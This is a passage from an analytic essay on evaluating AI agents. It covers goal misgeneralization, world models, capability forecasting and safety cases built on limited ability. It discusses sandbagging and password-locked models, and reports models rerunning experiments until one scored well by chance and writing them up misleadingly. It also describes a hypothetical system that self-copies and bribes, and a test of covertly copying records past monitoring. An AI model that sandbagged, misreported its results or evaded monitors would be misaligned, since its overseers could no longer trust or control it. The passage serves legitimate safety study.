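If the agent is a language model, an evaluator could ask it where the coin is, but its training to answer questions may also have misgeneralized. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that reports its own best estimate with one that reports whatever the person grading the answer would conclude. Suppose a human engineer grades answers about whether programs are correct. Both agents earn full marks as long as the engineer's grades are right. Their answers differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

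Friedl and colleagues prove that training that selects only for performance may produce the second agent, even if every grade was correct. The result assumes that the grader would make mistakes in some situation outside training. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely. In the coin example, an evaluator could reduce the risk by asking about levels whose layout a human can easily check, but an agent that answers honestly there might not do so in harder cases.

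An evaluator could read the coin's location from the network's internal activity instead of relying on the agent to answer honestly. But as the experiments on rhymes showed, a network can contain information it doesn't use, so the evaluator would also have to alter the activity that encodes the coin's location and see whether the agent changes course.

A wrong goal is much easier to tell from a wrong model when the policy is readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an agent whose whole policy is a small decision tree. The agent was trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout, not to find the goal in general. Few policies are small enough to read rule by rule, but when one is, there is no need to infer the agent's habits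 from test scores.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Agents' choices in new situations can be quite orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They next had each agent choose between two objects, for 276 different pairs, and summarized its choices by giving every object a score. In 89.73% of the pairs held back from the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

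Training did not require such consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young also fitted a model only to agents trained in one stage, and it could predict the preferences of agents trained in two.

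These agents clearly had more than a habit of moving in one direction, since the mazes varied. But they could see the whole maze, and going towards a visible object might take only reactive skill. A stable preference for red crosses also doesn't show whether the agent could predict the results of its moves. The experiment is better evidence about where wrong goals come from, and it suggests that an evaluator should look at all the rewards an agent has trained on, including early ones.

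### Training that looks for the exceptions

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how many exceptions are enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner. Let α be the share of training levels in which the cheese is somewhere else. Suppose total reward is between 0 and 1, and training stops when the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible.

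If α is no larger than ε, an agent that always goes to the corner can pass, because it loses at most α. For example, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the training score doesn't rule out such an agent. Suppose the two goals differ in 90% of levels after training, and that going to the corner can lower the agent's score by more than 0.8 in each of those levels. Its average score can then fall short of the best possible by more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

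The alternative is to have an adversary choose training levels where the agent falls furthest short. An agent that ignores the cheese then keeps getting levels with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the agent's worst average shortfall to within ε of the lowest achievable, its shortfall after training is also at most ε, for any mixture of the available levels. This version of the result assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. In their experiments, practical versions of the method prevented goal misgeneralization better than training on random levels, though not in every case.

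The guarantee holds only if the designers can generate the exceptional levels and reward the agent correctly in them. When the method works, it doesn't show what was wrong with the agent before, because the agent would lose reward in a level with the cheese in a new place whether it had a wrong goal, a wrong model or a habit.

### What it takes to cope with a changed environment

Swapping an agent's controls is a test of domain generalization, which requires more knowledge of the environment than task generalization does.

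To see why, suppose the warehouse has a door and a fan that the cart can't operate. The door is open with the fan running 40% of the time, closed with the fan off 40% of the time, open with the fan off 10% of the time, and closed with the fan running 10% of the time. The fan therefore runs 80% of the time when the door is open, and 50% of the time overall. Perhaps opening the door triggers a switch that usually starts the fan, or perhaps the fan usually blows the door open.

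The difference doesn't matter for goals in the unchanged warehouse, because a cart with the right frequencies can predict the fan from the door or the door from the fan, whichever causes the other. But if someone wedges the door open, the chance that the fan is running becomes 0.8 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second. To predict the effects of outside changes like this, the cart needs a causal model, which specifies what influences what and can't be derived from the frequencies alone.

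Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that decides well under enough changes to its environment must have a causal model of that environment. The proof assumes that the agent makes one decision, knows what has changed and has a fixed goal. If it decides optimally after every change in a large class, an observer can work out from its decisions the causal relations and probabilities of everything that affects success. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, meaning its expected score falls slightly short of the best possible, the errors in the inferred probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

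Their proof looks for the point at which a decision switches, as the betting goals did. Suppose the cart scores a point for guessing correctly whether the fan is running. The observer announces that someone will wedge the door open with probability p and will otherwise switch the fan off. If q is the chance that the fan runs when someone wedges the door, then

chance that the fan is running = p × q

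The best guess changes from "off" to "running" when this passes one half. If q is 0.8, that happens at p = 0.625. If q is 0.5, "running" never becomes the better guess. (To measure a q below one half, the observer can announce that the fan will otherwise be switched on.)

An optimal policy for one goal reveals little in an unchanged environment. But an agent that pursues that goal well under all these changes has enough information to pursue any other goal that depends on the same variables. The door and fan show that the reverse isn't true, because an agent could achieve every goal in the original warehouse and still be unprepared for the wedge.

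The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a prediction, so it doesn't apply directly to CoinRun. Richens and Everitt expected this restriction could be removed and, judging by its title, a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan does so.

A more serious problem is that the observer has to know the agent's goal, as Friedl and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent almost always reaches the right-hand end of a level, however someone rearranges the platforms. If it is scored on collecting coins, it has high regret, and the theorem supports no conclusion about it. Yet it might be the kind of robust agent from which one could recover a model if the goal were reaching the end. An evaluator who sees a low score after a change should therefore try other goals before concluding that the agent's model is poor.

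### What past behaviour allows an observer to predict

An evaluator may also want to know what an agent will do after a change that nobody has tested. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates the limits on such predictions. It assumes that the agent has a world model that correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment, and that the agent always picks the option its model rates highest.

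The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure in a certain range, whichever treatment they received. The system must now treat patients who also take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in that range. For patients who would have been in the range anyway, the second drug changes nothing and the training results still apply. For the other 60%, the training results don't limit the chance of recovery, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

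| Treatment | In range, recovered | In range, did not recover | Not in range | Possible recovery rate with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The lower limit for each treatment is its first number, and the upper limit is that number plus 0.6, which gives 0.2 to 0.8 for A and 0.4 to 1.0 for B. B's advantage over A could therefore be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on every training result. With the second drug, the recovery rates are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B in one model, and 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B in the other. A system with the first model would choose B and a system with the second would choose A, but a system's record doesn't show which model it has.

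The observer can rule out A only if B's lower limit is above A's upper limit. With no other information about the patient, this means that

P(in range and recovered, with B) + P(in range and not recovered, with A) > 1

If a share p of patients is in range with either treatment, and their recovery rates are r_B and r_A, the condition becomes

p > 1 / (1 + r_B − r_A)

Since r_B is 1 and r_A is 0.5, more than two thirds of the training patients would have to be in range. At 70%, B's recovery rate would be at least 0.70 and A's at most 0.65, so the observer could be sure that B's was higher. Even if B always worked in that range and A never did, more than half of the training patients would have to be in it. By the same reasoning, if the coin never moved in training, the training record doesn't limit what an agent will do when the coin moves.

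Observing the agent in several environments can narrow these ranges, while vague information about the change widens them. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, no record of its past decisions is enough to rule out either treatment.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the ranges further. Suppose the system pursues its own measure of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who really recovered. By that measure, B's advantage could be as low as 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. This lower limit can't rise above zero, however good the training record, because the assumption doesn't limit how many sick patients the system also counts as healthy. To predict the system's choice with certainty, the observer would need to know more about how its goal differs from the intended one.

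### Is a narrow model safer?

If an evaluator can't establish an agent's goal, evidence that its world model is narrow might seem reassuring, because an agent needs working capabilities to pursue a wrong goal competently. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the conditions for goal misgeneralization because agents trained without one tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail when anything changes.

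In the example of the two carts with different information about the ramp, cart B's error made it the safer cart if the ramp worked but Shelf was the wrong place to go. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if an agent plans with a biased estimate of reward, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

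The argument works when pursuing the wrong goal takes the agent outside the part of the environment that its model covers, but often the agent stays inside it. Moving the coin didn't change how the CoinRun agent had to jump or what the monsters did. Shah and colleagues describe another agent, trained in 25-step episodes to collect apples and avoid monsters. When they let it run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. Neither agent had to predict the result of an unfamiliar action, so a model that was accurate only on the training distribution would have been enough.

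These agents may not have needed even that. An agent that jumps at obstacles by reflex will reach the end of thousands of new levels, and an agent can follow a misleading partner without predicting anything beyond the next few moves. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents got better at chopping trees until it had cleared nearly the whole forest, which then took a long time to recover. Reactive skills are evidently enough for an agent to pursue a wrong goal effectively and do damage.

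The reply is that this kind of competence should fail when pursuing the wrong goal requires a new plan. If the only way to the right-hand end led left through a tunnel, an agent that just moves right would stay at the wall. The 2023 follow-up to CoinRun gives a hint of this. The standard agent got stuck in a situation where another agent, trained with a method meant to correct its goal, went back for the coin. The reply is plausible, but one such case is weak evidence, and a large enough set of reflexes might handle many detours.

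The protection a narrow model offers therefore depends on the harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system whose real goal is to have people approve its changes, and which eventually copies itself to other computers and steals money for bribes. Those steps require accurate predictions about situations far from its training tasks, and reflexes learned from writing code would hardly be enough. But the imagined system had also learned from text on the internet. An agent rewarded only on one narrow task may have acquired a much broader model elsewhere, and its performance on that task wouldn't show this.

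## Predicting what the agent will be able to do

A narrow record may understate or overstate what an agent can do, so an evaluator predicting the agent's future abilities should make two separate forecasts. One is a floor, a minimum level of ability that the agent has or that someone could easily give it. The other is a ceiling, a level it won't exceed. Success on diagnostic multi-step goals supports a limited kind of floor. Narrow success doesn't support a ceiling, although some prominent arguments that AI systems are safe depend on one.

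### From a transition table to new goals

Richens and colleagues offer their main theorem as a possible explanation of emergent capabilities, which are abilities a model shows without having been trained for them. An accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, without further experience of the environment. If an agent can only do well at its training tasks by encoding such a model, training has also given it the information it needs for tasks it has never seen. They conclude that some sets of simple tasks require enough knowledge to generalize, "in principle", to any task.

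How much this predicts depends on the version of the theorem. As stated, the theorem assumes that the agent is already competent at every goal up to some depth, so the only abilities left to predict are for deeper goals. The proof supports a version that assumes competence only at the diagnostic bets, and this is the version that could explain surprising abilities.

Suppose a cart stores the switch point for each transition in the warehouse. On a counting bet, it uses the switch point to place its opening bet and then drives at random, which does as well as possible. For any other goal, it always uses *fast*. If it starts at Dock and must be at Shelf exactly two steps later, it succeeds with probability 0.21, while the best plan succeeds with probability 0.72. An engineer could reconstruct the table from the cart's bets and find that plan in a minute, but the cart cannot.

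Someone who has just learned the rules of chess is in a similar position. The rules specify exactly what every move does to the board, and in principle they determine perfect play.

Zhu describes three ways to get from a world model to behaviour. An agent can search through the model when it has to decide, a developer can train a policy on experience simulated with the model, or the agent can act directly through a policy it has already learned. The first two require a planner or a training run as well as the model. The planner also has to be good, since the block-stacking search that Khetarpal and colleagues ran on a perfect simulator failed badly when it had the wrong list of possible actions. The third requires neither a planner nor more training, but the theorem doesn't establish how well it will work for goals outside the diagnostic set.

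The floor also gets lower as plans get longer. Suppose every number in the extracted warehouse table is within ε of the truth and each row adds up to 1. Over T steps, the table's prediction of any plan's chance of success is then off by at most Tε. The plan that looks best may be overrated by that much, and the plan that really is best may be underrated by the same amount, so

loss in the chance of success ≤ 2Tε

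With ε = 0.05, a perfect planner loses at most 0.2 over two steps. Over ten steps the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 0.2 would require a table five times as accurate, and therefore bets about 25 times as deep. Most plans would do better than this worst case. But this world has only three places, and in larger worlds small errors in many entries can add up to more.

So the floor describes what someone could extract from the agent or train it to do, and its relevance depends on who has access to the network's weights. A company that uses the agent as it comes gets only its present behaviour. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can add a planner or train the agent further, and the floor becomes a more realistic guide to what people will do with the agent.

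### Why narrow success gives no ceiling

The myopia theorem shows that an agent can make optimal one-step choices without a world model. To put a ceiling on what the agent will be able to do, we would need evidence that it has no world model, and the theorem doesn't provide that. Poor results on longer tasks don't either, because the agent may have a world model but plan badly.

Suppose a cart has the exact warehouse table, but a fault in its planner makes it pick the worse gear whenever a goal takes more than one step. It performs perfectly on one-step goals, but succeeds at the two-step task with probability 0.17, compared with 0.41 if it chose gears at random. An evaluator would reasonably conclude that the cart can't plan, and couldn't tell from its record that correcting one line of code would make it optimal.

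The main theorem does imply a ceiling of sorts when an agent's information is wrong. If the number implied by an agent's bets is off by e, for a transition with true probability P, then on at least one of the bets of depth n its failure rate satisfies

δ ≥ 1 − 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)e²)

Cart A's bets implied that the ramp always leads to Shelf, when the true chance was 0.05. With ten trips, and therefore a depth of 21, its failure rate on some bet must be at least 0.99. But an evaluator can work this out only after finding the cart's mistaken estimate, and the limit on its success lasts only until the cart corrects that estimate, which might take a few trips down the ramp. Richens and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in general, arguing that in domains that are too hard to learn in advance, no agent can be sure of succeeding over long horizons, and agents will have to learn on the job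 at whatever speed the domain allows.

The most direct check for hidden ability in a language model is fine-tuning, a relatively short round of extra training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain skills only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password would have greatly underestimated these models. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully restore a locked skill, and it sometimes unlocked other skills too, even ones with a different password.

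The researchers had hidden these skills on purpose, so it isn't clear how well the result carries over to skills that a model merely fails to use. Fine-tuning was also less reliable without good demonstrations, and people can't demonstrate abilities they don't have. Still, failure after fine-tuning is much better evidence of a limit than failure on an ordinary test. For example, the orbit-predicting network predicted force badly even after extra training on that task.

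### How far success has carried over

Forecasts about current AI systems mostly rely on measured trends, because the theorems rarely apply. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon differs from both depth and the number of steps the model takes. For example, copying out a long list by hand might take a person all day but requires hardly any foresight.

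In a January note for METR (2026), one of the study's main authors wrote that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study appeared. The author also warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. An eight-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a human eight hours, not that it can work alone for eight hours.

A time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons differed by more than a factor of a hundred between benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of around an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on tasks operating a computer through its screen. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are out of date, but the size of the spread is still a good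 reason not to assume that a horizon measured on software tasks will hold in another field.

METR has since found it difficult to measure the limits of the strongest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks were too easy to provide one, and Mythos 5 completed some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving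 rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The research group Epoch AI has tested more directly whether skill at parts of AI research carries over to a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which a model has to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The full report of the same name (Owen, 2026) gives Fable 5's figure as 2%, which the shorter account treats as no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups didn't make this clear.

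A follow-up tested what happens when the model already has the answer. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and showed signs of having memorized it. Astra scored highest, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of the paper's method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when it was allowed to read the paper. For this task, a description of the technique should be more useful than most of what a world model contains, even though it isn't a table of transition probabilities. So these results are some evidence that information alone is a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do.

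The test results are weaker evidence of a lasting limit. The test involved a single technique, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Other tests have found a similar gap between narrow and open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the evaluations in which agents make progress on AI research use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its general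 index of AI capabilities.

### Safety arguments from limited ability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument is attractive because it seems to require no assumptions about the model's goals, which are hard to determine. But the developer does have to establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this kind of argument. Its case that misaligned models pose little risk begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly with scale.

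In October, METR published an outside assessment of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, as the company claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to alignment training or safeguards. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

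METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the models' limited ability when it judged two earlier Claude models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report, had less evidence of such limits. The newest model did so well on Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they no longer showed a limit. The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 staff, and METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by the same model and based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Ordinary use may not include the rare situations in which a model would behave differently.

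The argument from limited ability is also circular, and more tests of the same kind can't fix that. A failed test shows a limit only if the model was trying to pass. Developers can probably assume it was if it has the goals they intended, but the argument was supposed to work without assuming anything about its goals. A model with other goals might underperform deliberately (researchers call this sandbagging). Fine-tuning makes the argument less dependent on the model's cooperation, and the password experiments suggest that it often works. Fine-tuning is least reliable for abilities that no human can demonstrate, which may well include the most dangerous ones.

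Even a well-supported ceiling on capabilities soon goes out of date. If time horizons keep growing sixfold every nine months, a developer whose current model has half the horizon needed for some harmful project will have a model with the full horizon in about three and a half months. That is only slightly longer than the delay in publishing the October review, which appeared about three months after the date it covered.

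A model may also have a large effect without being able to do a whole job, for example by speeding up researchers whose projects it couldn't complete itself. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

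### From a record to a forecast

Suppose a software agent has repaired 140 of 200 faulty programs, each of which would take a person about an hour to fix. The evaluator has also offered it lottery bets on whether each of 50 commands will work, with ten lotteries per command, and its average failure rate on those bets is 1%. Its owner wants to know whether it could move a company's records to a new database, which would take a person about eight hours. A safety team wants to know whether it could secretly copy the records during the move.

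If new faults come from the same source as those in the record, the agent's success rate on them is probably between 64% and 76%. The record also implies, by Nayebi's bound, that the agent's choices encode the 50 commands' chances of success with a typical error of at most √(0.02 + 0.0025) = 0.15. This guarantees a minimum accuracy for the estimates someone could extract, but a rather low one. Five commands that each work 90% of the time will all work 59% of the time. A planner that underestimated each command's chance of success by 0.15 would estimate 24%.

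Any forecast about the eight-hour job is an extrapolation. One simple approach is to treat the job as eight one-hour pieces that succeed or fail independently. The forecast then depends mostly on what happens after a piece fails.

| After a failed piece | Chance that a piece ends well | Chance that all eight do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't notice, or can't fix it | 0.70 | 6% |
| The agent notices and fixes half of its failures | 0.85 | 27% |
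| One fresh attempt, as likely to work as the first | 0.91 | 47% |
| Up to two fresh attempts | 0.97 | 80% |

The record doesn't show which row applies. A new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first only if failures are due to chance. If the agent failed because it was wrong about a tool, it will probably fail again in the same way. It also might not notice, given how misleadingly the models in Epoch AI's test reported their own results.

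The owner can learn more from the 60 failures they already have than from another 200 faulty programs, which would hardly improve the forecast. In the first row, uncertainty about the 70% moves the forecast only between 3% and 11%, while uncertainty about recovery moves it between 6% and 80%. To measure recovery, the owner can ask the agent whether each repair worked, without showing it the hidden tests, and let it try again whenever it thinks the repair failed. They should mix in some of the successful repairs, so that an agent that always reports failure doesn't look perceptive. If half of the failures become successes, the forecast is about 27%. The owner should then run a few complete trials on a copy of the records, because moving a database differs from repairing programs and a mistake in one piece can spoil the next.

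The safety team can't infer an upper limit on the agent's abilities from any of this. The record contains no attempts at secret copying, and if the agent didn't copy anything in the trials, it may have had no reason to. The most informative test would be to fine-tune a copy of the agent on a few demonstrations of secret copying, in a sealed-off system, and count how often it then gets past the monitoring. If it fails in all of 50 attempts, its success rate with those tools and that training is probably below 6%. If it often succeeds, the team can no longer argue that the agent lacks the ability, and has to restrict its access to the records or improve the monitoring.
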